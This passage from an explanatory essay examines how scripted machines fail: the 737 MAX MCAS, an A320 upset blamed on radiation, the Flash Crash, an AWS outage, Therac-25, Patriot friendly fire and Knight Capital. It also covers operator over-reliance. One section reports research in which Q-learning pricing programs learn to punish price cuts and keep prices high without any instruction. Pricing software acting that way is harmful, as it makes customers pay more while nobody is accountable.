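The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, published a review when it allowed the aircraft to fly again. According to FAA (2020), false data from a single sensor activated MCAS. Pilots could counter its nose-down command with the electric trim switch on the control column, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which gave another nose-down command five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer raise the nose with the control column alone.

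Different faults produced the false readings. The Indonesian investigators, whose findings the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, concluded that someone had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor during an earlier repair. In the Ethiopian accident, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an object, most likely a bird, struck the sensor's vane and broke it off. The Ethiopian investigators, parts of whose report the NTSB disputed, also blamed repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false reading, as AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports. Both faults had the same effect because each gave MCAS a high reading, which was enough to trigger it.

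The MAX already carried a second sensor that could have exposed the false reading. In the revised software, MCAS does not use a sensor's value if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle rises, and a limit on its commands leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose.

The original design also depended on Boeing's assumption that crews would respond to a malfunction in a certain way. The Indonesian investigators found that this was consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. Partly because of this assumption, a design that relied on one sensor "met all certification requirements". After the first crash, the FAA told crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabilizer moved by itself, but the second crash happened four months later.

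### Corrupted data on the A320

A computer can corrupt an accurate sensor reading. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots. In *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) says the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, as summarized in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries.

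A month later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Computers store numbers as ones and zeros, and a charged particle that strikes a memory chip can flip one of them. In a 16-bit number, flipping the last digit changes the value by 1, and flipping the first changes it by 32,768. The program uses the new number as it would any other unless someone has programmed a check for such errors.

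According to the alert quoted by AeroInside, the vulnerability was in one type of flight-control computer running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail that raise or lower the nose, could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. European regulators required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for short ferry flights without passengers. Industry sources said the recall would cover about 6,000 jets, more than half of the worldwide A320 fleet, according to The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025).

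Airbus did not say publicly which data the radiation might have corrupted. If it corrupted a stored measurement, the program may have followed its instructions correctly with a wrong number. If it corrupted part of the program, the rules changed, although nobody edited them and the machine learned nothing. Calling a scripted machine's rules fixed therefore assumes that its memory stays intact.

### People within a robot's reach

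Many industrial robots repeat programmed movements, and their safety depends on fences that keep people away. In July 1984, a man operating a die-casting machine in Michigan went within reach of a running robot, apparently to clear scrap metal from the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole, and he died. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the US agency that investigated, recommended barriers with gates that stop the robot when opened.

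The robot's program triggered movements based on the state of the machinery around it, such as a casting that was ready to remove. The man's presence was not among its inputs, so the robot moved as it would have in an empty enclosure. The Moscow chess robot injured a boy's finger in much the same way.

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, used a keyword search of federal records of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots. That is about 1.6 a year, somewhat more than the one a year that newspapers repeated after the Moscow accident. Most of the robots were stationary, and in most cases the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Many of the deaths happened during maintenance, when workers may have to go behind the fence that normally protects them. The records don't establish that every robot was following its program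 correctly, and the search may have missed some deaths.

A fence keeps people away from a robot most of the time, so the assumption that nobody is nearby usually holds. If someone gets inside, the robot needs a sensor or a gate switch to respond. A gate switch protects workers only if they leave it connected while they repair the machine.

### When nothing has malfunctioned

Car makers have separate standards for functions that malfunction and functions that work as designed but are inadequate. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, meaning behaviour that departs from the design intent, whether because a part broke or a programmer made a mistake. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers inadequate functions under the heading "safety of the intended functionality".

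Suppose a car brakes hard on an open road because the radar reflection from a metal bridge resembles that of a stopped lorry. Every component may be working. The weakness, called a functional insufficiency in the safety standard ISO 21448, may be that nobody specified how the car should respond to bridges, or that the radar cannot distinguish a bridge from a lorry. The bridge is the triggering condition, meaning the circumstance in which the weakness leads to dangerous behaviour. Makers following ISO 21448 look for such conditions, including ones nobody has yet thought of, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

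Neither standard was written for missiles, rockets or factory robots, but the distinction is useful for them too. It also helps to ask separately whether the computer followed its program, since a program can contain a mistake and still run exactly as written.

| Case | Did the computer carry out the written instructions? | Did the instructions match the designers' intentions? | Was the intended function adequate for the conditions? |
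|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Yes | No, because programmers updated only some of the time conversions | No, because the design assumed a few hours of running |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Yes | Yes, including the shutdown | No, because the limits suited Ariane 4's trajectory |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Yes | Yes for MCAS, but not for an alert that the two sensors disagreed | No, because one false reading was enough to activate MCAS |
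| A320, 2025 | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | No, if Airbus is right about the radiation |
| Michigan robot, 1984 | Probably | Probably | Only while nobody was within reach |

The Ariane 5 failure is the clearest example of a specified function that was inadequate. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that the supplier of the rocket's inertial reference unit "was only following the specification given to it". A mathematical proof that the unit met its specification would also have proved that it would shut down after the error.

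The two categories can also overlap. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one of two sensors gave false readings, and the function that used it was inadequate because it could not handle them. Boeing also made a more ordinary mistake. It had intended every MAX to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display.

Testing a program against its specification can find mistakes like the missing alert, but it can't reveal that the specification is wrong for the conditions, because testers use the specification to decide whether a result is correct. Finding that kind of error requires comparing the specification with real conditions, for example by simulating Ariane 5's real trajectory.

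### The objection that these are only human errors

A defender of scripted machines might reply that people caused all of these failures. People left a conversion unprotected, relied on one sensor, and corrected the Patriot's time conversion in only some of the places that needed it. Arthur Samuel made the general point when he replied to Wiener that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. The objection is largely correct about the causes, although in the case of the particle from the Sun, only the lack of protection against it could be a design error.

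When a scripted machine fails because of a programmer's mistake, as happened at Dhahran, the source of the mistake matters for deciding who is responsible, and it rules out explanations in which the machine has motives. But it does not make the machine less dangerous to people.

Some of these mistakes did not result from obvious carelessness. Ariane's engineers examined the variable that later caused the failure and reached the wrong conclusion about it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that reviews in a programme of that size deal with thousands of potential problems, and that design errors like this one are not easy to detect. Boeing's assumption about pilots agreed with industry guidelines.

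Some of these failures were more foreseeable than "nobody foresaw it" implies. The Army knew that the Patriot's range gate drifted, and a simple calculation would have shown when the drift became critical, but officials did not expect a battery to run long enough to miss a Scud. In each of the two 737 MAX crashes, the crew faced a sequence of commands that the designers had expected pilots to handle. The failures were foreseeable to different degrees, but the people who could have prevented them did not expect the machines to act as they did in those circumstances.

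Human error can also explain many failures of learned systems, because people choose their data, objectives and uses. Blaming human error for the failures of scripted machines therefore does little to show that these machines are less dangerous. Learned systems also struggle when conditions differ from those in their training data, a problem researchers call distribution shift.

Because people had introduced the fault, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and check each one against the limits of the equipment. This would probably have caught the velocity error. The method is less reliable for assumptions about people and surroundings, because there is no complete list of them.

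### Reproducing and repairing the fault

Fixed rules helped investigators of the Ariane 501 and Patriot failures identify the operation that had gone wrong and explain why. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board ran the inertial reference unit's software with the trajectory data from the flight and reproduced the events that led to its shutdown. It also read the relevant code and recovered the units' memories from the wreckage. GAO examined the Patriot's programs and some of its machine instructions, and checked the Army's correction by repeating the important calculations.

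Investigators can reproduce a failure more easily when they can recreate the condition that caused it. For example, they can set a clock to 100 hours or feed a program a rocket's trajectory. A fault that depends on a particle hitting a specific part of a memory chip is harder to reproduce, even if the program never changes.

Once engineers have corrected a program, they can install the same correction in every copy, as they did in the A320 recall. But until then, every copy has the same weakness. A single software version made thousands of A320s vulnerable at once, whereas a worn part usually affects one aircraft at a time.

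Fixing the rules can also be slow. Installing a new version of the Patriot's software took a battery out of service for at least one to two hours, and the version that corrected the clock took ten days to reach Dhahran. The FAA's review of the 737 MAX took more than 22 months and 60,000 hours of work, because engineers had to establish that the new rules did not create new dangers and that pilots could cope when those rules failed.

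A frozen model shares some of these advantages, since engineers can often replay a failure with the same input and then replace every copy. But the Patriot's investigators could trace the failure to particular calculations and explain what each was for, which is much harder when training has spread a behaviour across millions of parameters.

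## How several scripted machines produce harm that none was written to cause

A scripted machine may share its surroundings with other scripted machines. Suppose a heater runs whenever a room is below 22°C, and an air conditioner from another company runs whenever the room is above 20°C. Each works properly alone. Together, they both run all day while the room is between 20°C and 22°C, which wastes electricity even though neither was written to do so.

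The two devices form a feedback loop, in which each device's output becomes the other's input. If the first turns an input *x* into *f*(*x*), and the second turns that into *g*(*f*(*x*)), the next round starts from *g*(*f*(*x*)). What happens over many rounds depends on both *f* and *g*, and the people who wrote *f* may never have seen *g*.

### A book for $23 million

In 2011, a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. According to Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the prices of the new copies went up every day in a fixed pattern:

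- Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook.
- A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Eisen worked out these rules from the prices and never saw the programs, but the pattern held for a week. Each full round multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

After *n* rounds, a starting price *p* becomes *p* × 1.2684ⁿ. A book that starts at $100 costs about $1,080 after 10 rounds, $125,000 after 30 and $23.4 million after 52. The formula also fits the prices Eisen recorded. Eight rounds take the price from the $3,536,675.57 he saw on his second day of watching to the peak of $23,698,655.93.

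Prices keep rising if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, stay the same if it is exactly 1, and fall if it is below 1. Two sellers who both used profnath's rule would lower their prices by about 0.34% a round until someone stopped them.

A price cap in either program would have stopped the prices from climbing. If profnath had refused to charge more than $200, bordeebook's price would have stopped at 1.270589 × $200, or about $254. Eisen noted that neither program had such a "sanity check".

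Both rules make some sense against a rival who sets prices by hand. Profnath probably wanted to offer the cheapest new copy by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy one from another seller if an order came in, so it had to charge more than that seller did. On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much, so bordeebook's rule was evidently still running.

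The loop was slow, it involved one book, and the sellers risked little more than a lost sale. Feedback between programs that trade thousands of times a second leaves people much less time to notice.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave the official explanation in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the report's summary.

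Investors were already nervous about European debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to target 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had used several methods that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

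High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly, probably bought the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts at once, so they soon began selling as well, often to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others, but their holdings grew by only about 200. The sell program counted this trading as volume and sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

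A simplified model shows how the loop works. Let *s*ₜ be the number of contracts the program sells in minute *t*, and *B* the number that others would trade anyway. Let *r* be how many times each contract changes hands after the program offers it, counting the first sale. Then

*s*ₜ₊₁ = 0.09 × (*B* + *r* × *s*ₜ)

Each contract the program sells in one minute adds 0.09 × *r* contracts to its sales in the next. If *r* is above about 11, this number is greater than 1 and sales keep growing, just as the book prices did. Below that point, feedback still speeds up the selling, and the program settles at about twice the speed if contracts change hands six times instead of once. The real value of *r* would have varied from minute to minute.

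By 2:45 p.m., the value of outstanding orders to buy E-Minis had fallen to less than 1% of its level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stabilized when trading resumed and soon began to rise, although the sell program kept running until about 2:51.

Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that people could check why. This was a reasonable precaution for each firm, but together the pauses removed buyers when sellers most needed them. Some orders then traded at "stub quotes", placeholder prices far from the market that firms posted only because they had to offer to buy and sell at all times. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

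People still disagree about the cause. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel before they were filled. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this with a millisecond record of all E-Mini orders, down to ten price levels on each side. They found that large imbalances among orders far from the current price, like those in the accusation, had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao probably did not cause the crash and could not have foreseen it, and that the regulators' account fitted the data. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing later that year, but his plea did not establish that he caused the crash.

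Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that reports of trades in a major share fund arrived later and later as the crash developed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The researchers could not tell whether the delays had frightened traders away or were only a symptom of heavy trading, so the five-second pause may deserve less credit for the recovery than it usually gets. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

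The Flash Crash is less clear evidence about scripted machines than the book is. Researchers have no access to the trading programs, some of which may have learned, and people made many of the decisions to stop buying. But the 9% rule was fixed, and the regulators' explanation doesn't require any program to have learned or malfunctioned. By contrast, the trading firm Knight Capital lost money in 2012 because it installed software incorrectly.

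### Two copies of one program

Feedback between different companies' programs can surprise people because nobody designed the whole system. But on 19 and 20 October 2025, programs that one company had designed to work together caused an outage of more than 14 hours at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other businesses.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the directory entry for DynamoDB, a database service, in Northern Virginia. Computers use this directory, the Domain Name System (DNS), to convert a service's name into numerical addresses. At AWS, a program called the Planner regularly wrote new lists of addresses, or plans. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into the directory. AWS ran three so that the others could continue if one failed. The outage began as follows:

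1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and a second Enactor put one of the newest into the directory.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied. One of these was the old plan that was now in use.
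5. The directory entry was left with no addresses, and the inconsistency prevented every Enactor from making further updates. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process reaches a step first. Checking a plan's age and deleting old plans are both sensible, and they do no harm in most orders. But two programs that each carry out ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three such programs in about 5.6 trillion, so a team could test each program thoroughly and never try the order that causes a failure.

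The two guidance units on the first Ariane 5 rocket also ran identical software, and both failed because of the same error. The Enactors, by contrast, went wrong because they were at different stages of the same work. Running several copies of a program can therefore be dangerous whether or not they behave alike.

Engineers restored the DNS information in a little over two and a half hours, but the outage continued for almost twelve more. The program that manages AWS's physical servers has to keep renewing a "lease" on each one, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Later, an automatic health check removed working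 equipment from service because the equipment's network settings had not yet arrived. Engineers then switched off the automatic response to these checks.

This is the company's own account, but it details several weaknesses in its designs. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, could remove when health checks failed. Like a cap on the price of a book, such a limit stops a loop from going too far even if nobody has predicted what will start it.

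### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have accidents of this kind, however well people run them. He developed the idea after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small failures combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time.

Perrow classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. On an assembly line, a fault at one station mostly affects the next, and everyone can see where it is. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other along paths that the designers did not plan or that operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly and with little slack, so a problem spreads before people can step in. A loosely coupled system has delays, spare stocks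 or other ways of doing the work.

Perrow expected unavoidable accidents where complex interactions and tight coupling occur together, because he thought an organization could not meet the demands of both. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow a prepared response at once. He also warned that extra safety devices could make things worse by adding more interactions.

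The fly book's pricing was loosely coupled, since the sellers had weeks to notice the price. E-Mini trading in May 2010 was tightly coupled, and so was the market for shares linked to it. The AWS outage supports Perrow's warning about safety devices, because the company had added the extra Enactors for reliability and the health checks to keep faulty equipment out of service.

Researchers who studied "high-reliability organizations" objected that some organizations manage what Perrow considered impossible. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), discussed air traffic control, an electricity company and US Navy aircraft carriers, which all did dangerous, tightly coupled work with very few serious accidents. On a carrier, officers give orders through the usual hierarchy in quiet periods. When many aircraft are landing, whoever knows most about the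 problem makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop flight operations. Constant training and open reporting of mistakes help people switch between these ways of working.

Defenders of Perrow replied that a system with a good safety record can have had narrow escapes that the record doesn't show. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the history of US nuclear weapons, which had never detonated by accident, and found a series of incidents that could have ended much worse. But Perrow's theory offers no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, so people can easily call a system complex after it fails, and can answer any good record by saying that the accident has not happened yet.

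The research on reliable organizations gives good reason to doubt that accidents are inevitable where people have time to act, but it is less reassuring about fast machines. A sailor who can see the deck can stop a landing, but the worst of the fall in E-Minis was over in less than five minutes. At AWS, engineers began investigating immediately and still took 50 minutes to identify the source of the outage. When programs interact faster than people can respond, people have to build in pauses, caps and speed limits beforehand. They also have to test these measures together, since each one is another rule that can interact with the rest.

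Neither of the properties Perrow described depends on learning. His examples were mostly power stations, chemical plants, ships and aircraft, and a collection of fixed rules can have both properties.

### High prices without an agreement

Interacting programs can also do harm for months while everything works and every company is satisfied. Economists have found that the programs shops use to set prices could do this.

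Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices from the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two changed them weekly. The fastest responded quickly to slower rivals' price changes, as a program with a preset rule would. For the same products, the retailer that changed prices daily charged 10% more than the fastest, and those that changed them weekly charged about 30% more.

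Fast, automatic undercutting may leave customers paying more. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives an example in which two retailers would normally each charge $15, but one installs a program that always charges $3 less than the other. The slower retailer knows that cutting its price won't win customers for long, because the program will respond at once. It therefore has less reason to keep its price low, and the two prices might settle at $20 and $17.

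Some invented sales figures show that the argument works. Suppose costs are zero and a retailer that charges *p* while its rival charges *q* sells

255 − 11*p* + 5*q*

units. If both set prices independently, neither can gain by moving away from $15, and each earns $2,475. With the program in place, *q* is always *p* − 3, so the slower retailer sells 240 − 6*p* units. Its earnings, *p* × (240 − 6*p*), are highest at $20, where it makes $2,400. Going back to $15 would bring in only $2,250, because the program would charge $12. The faster retailer now earns $2,856. Every customer pays more than $15, although the only rule in the program is to be cheaper than the competition.

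Brown and MacKay fitted a more realistic model to their data and estimated that pricing algorithms raised average prices across the five retailers by 5%, and profits by 10%, compared with ordinary competition. The estimate covers one type of product and depends on the model's assumptions about how shops and customers behave. The result may also not have been an accident, since a retailer may choose an undercutting rule because it discourages rivals from cutting prices. Even so, this effect does not require the companies to communicate or the programs to learn.

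*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers, only one of which needs to learn. The first seller's program has a "no-regret" guarantee, meaning that over time it earns almost as much as the best single fixed price would have. The second seller can draw its prices at random from a fixed list and ignore its rival.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and customers will pay up to $100 and buy from whichever seller is cheaper. The second seller charges $100 half the time and $49 the other half. If the first charges $48, it always makes the sale and earns $48. If it charges $99, it makes the sale half the time and earns $49.50 on average. A no-regret program therefore learns to charge $99, and customers pay an average of $74, although ordinary competition would bring the price close to zero. The second seller never threatens or even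 reacts to the first. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that high prices follow for any no-regret program, as long as the second seller earns at least what random pricing would bring. Their proofs guarantee only a small fraction of the price a monopolist would charge, but their numerical results suggest about 74% of it.

When both programs learn, they can also discover how to punish each other for cutting prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe experiments by Calvano and others with Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn. If one program cut its price, the other lowered its own, and both then slowly returned to a high price, although nobody had programmed this strategy.

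It is unclear how often this happens in real shops. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of the experiments use Q-learning, and there is no evidence that sellers widely use it to set prices. Brookings adds that in some simulations the programs stop colluding if they start with simple knowledge, such as that lower prices attract more customers.

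Programs can therefore keep prices high without learning, but learning removes the need for anyone to think of the strategy and makes the strategy harder to find. An investigator with access to a scripted program can read the line that sets a price $3 below a rival's. In a Q-learning program, the punishment for a price cut is spread over a table of numbers learned by trial and error, so the investigator may have to cut a price and watch how the program responds.

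## How operators lose control of a machine that works as written

Many scripted machines have an operator who is supposed to step in when something goes wrong. The operator learns what the machine should do, watches it, and stops it if it does anything else. Research on automation since the 1980s suggests that this job is much harder than it sounds, even when the machine is predictable, and that a machine which rarely fails can be especially hard to supervise.

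### Use, over-reliance, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. A factory boiler with a scripted controller can illustrate all of them:

- Use means that operators choose when to switch the automation on or off. An operator might start the boiler by hand and then let the controller run it.
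- Misuse means over-reliance, and involves no wish to do harm. The controller has always kept the pressure steady, so the operator stops checking it.
- Disuse means neglecting automation that would help. After too many false alarms, the operator disconnects the alarm.
- Abuse means that designers or managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people involved. A manager installs controllers on six boilers and leaves one person to watch them all.

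Abuse happens before the operator does anything, and Parasuraman and Riley thought it could promote both over-reliance and disuse. Over-reliance gets more attention because it leads to dramatic accidents, but Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, note that research has often found both over-reliance and disuse.

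It can be reasonable to ignore a badly designed alarm. Suppose a boiler develops a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours, and its alarm catches every fault but also sounds by mistake in 1% of the other hours. The operator will hear about 100 false alarms for each real one. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right about 99% of the time but will miss every dangerous fault.

### The ironies of automation

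In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulties of supervising machines at a time when most industrial control was still simple by today's standards. She drew mainly on process industries, such as chemical plants, and on aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. These usually include watching the machine and taking over in an emergency.

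Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes decisions faster than people and takes more into account, operators can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

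Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, and the automation has removed that practice. Bainbridge reported that experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. Operators who have spent years only watching may have become beginners again, and they take over when the process is already behaving strangely. They also lack a sense of what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early for their shift to get it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

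A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a leak that grows by 10 litres a minute every hour, a controller can keep the level constant by opening the inlet further. If the inlet can supply an extra 80 litres a minute, the level will stay the same for eight hours. After that, the inlet will be fully open and the level will fall faster and faster. An operator who watches only the level will have no warning before it starts to fall, because the controller is working correctly.

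Operators can also be wrong about which mode a machine is in, meaning which of several sets of rules it is applying. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after drifting off course for 24 hours, according to Lee and See. An antenna cable had come loose, and the satellite receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and ignores currents. Small letters on the display indicated the change, but the officers missed them, and the autopilot kept steering by the estimate. Under dead reckoning, a sideways current of only half a knot puts a ship 12 nautical miles off course in a day. The receiver responded to the loose cable as its makers had programmed it to.

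### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which installed eleven in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, died of their injuries. A third patient, in Yakima, Washington, already had terminal cancer but died of complications related to his overdose.

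The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because the metal parts that produced and evened out the X-rays absorbed much of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each type of treatment. Most treatments used X-rays, so operators sometimes typed "x" out of habit when they meant "e". In Tyler, on 21 March 1986, this led to an overdose:

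1. The operator typed "x" and went quickly through the rest of the form. When she reached the bottom of the screen, the program began to set up the beam for X-rays. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds.
2. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds were over.
3. The program was supposed to check for changes while it set the magnets, but because of a programming error it stopped checking after the first one. It kept the beam settings for X-rays.
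4. Another part of the program did register the change, and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
5. The screen showed the corrected treatment and the message "beam ready", and the operator switched on the beam.

The patient's prescription was for 180 rads of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose.

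The machine then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. According to the display, it had delivered 6 of the 202 units of radiation the operator had requested. So she pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did after a pause, while the patient was trying to get up from the table. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

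Her response is easier to understand given what operators had learned about the machine. One operator testified that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and staff attributed all of them to doses that were too low. Operators therefore had good reason to ignore the warnings and to trust the machine, and each habit made the other more dangerous.

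The timing fault appeared only when someone edited the form quickly, as skilled operators did but testers might never do. After the first overdose in Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital began using it again on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce the error. He had to practise before he could type fast enough. AECL reproduced it only after he explained that speed mattered.

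An older model, the Therac-20, had the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew whenever a new class of students made unusual edits, but nobody was hurt because separate electrical circuits kept the beam off. On the Therac-25, AECL had left many of these protections to the software. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure. This resembles what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse, since the design made operators depend on checks that the company had not properly examined.

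Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors, while most computer-related accidents result from wrong or missing requirements. The accidents are still good evidence about how operators supervise machines, because an operator facing a false display has the same problem whichever kind of mistake caused it.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to fire at an incoming missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots fired at friendly aircraft. SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work* reports that a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado in March, killing both people aboard. Two days later, a battery locked on to an American F-16 but did not fire. A week after that, another missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The F-16's pilot had bombed the radar that was tracking him,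 according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder, a device that answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, it said the Patriot crew had fired "in perceived self-defense in accordance with existing procedures". A British inquiry also thought the transponder had probably failed, but it criticised the Patriot system as well. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, using criteria broad enough to fit a friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

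The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. SpaceNews reported that the panel also found problems with identifying aircraft and combining data from different sensors. These findings are compatible with the explanation that the Tornado did not identify itself because its transponder was broken. They explain why the Patriot's crew then had so little chance of discovering who was in the aircraft.

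Human approval adds little protection if the person sees only the machine's conclusion. A crew that sees a symbol for a hostile missile will usually accept it, since the crew and the computer depend on the same data. Similarly, the backup unit on the first Ariane 5 rocket was useless because it ran the same program as the main one. To check the computer independently, the Patriot crew would have needed other information, such as the planned routes of friendly aircraft or a picture from another radar.

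The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed. The panel also called the Patriot a substantial success overall. According to Fox News, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so about two in eleven of the targets they destroyed were friendly. Crews told to distrust the computer might have spared the two aircraft but also let a missile through.

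### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Staff at Knight Capital, the trading firm that installed software incorrectly in 2012, had more time than the Patriot crew but still could not stop the damage. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when it had bought or sold enough shares, and nobody tested whether the function still worked without it.

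In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading scheme due to start on 1 August. The code replaced Power Peg and reused the marker that had once activated it. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no colleague checked the work. When trading began, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker still activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter was no longer there to stop it.

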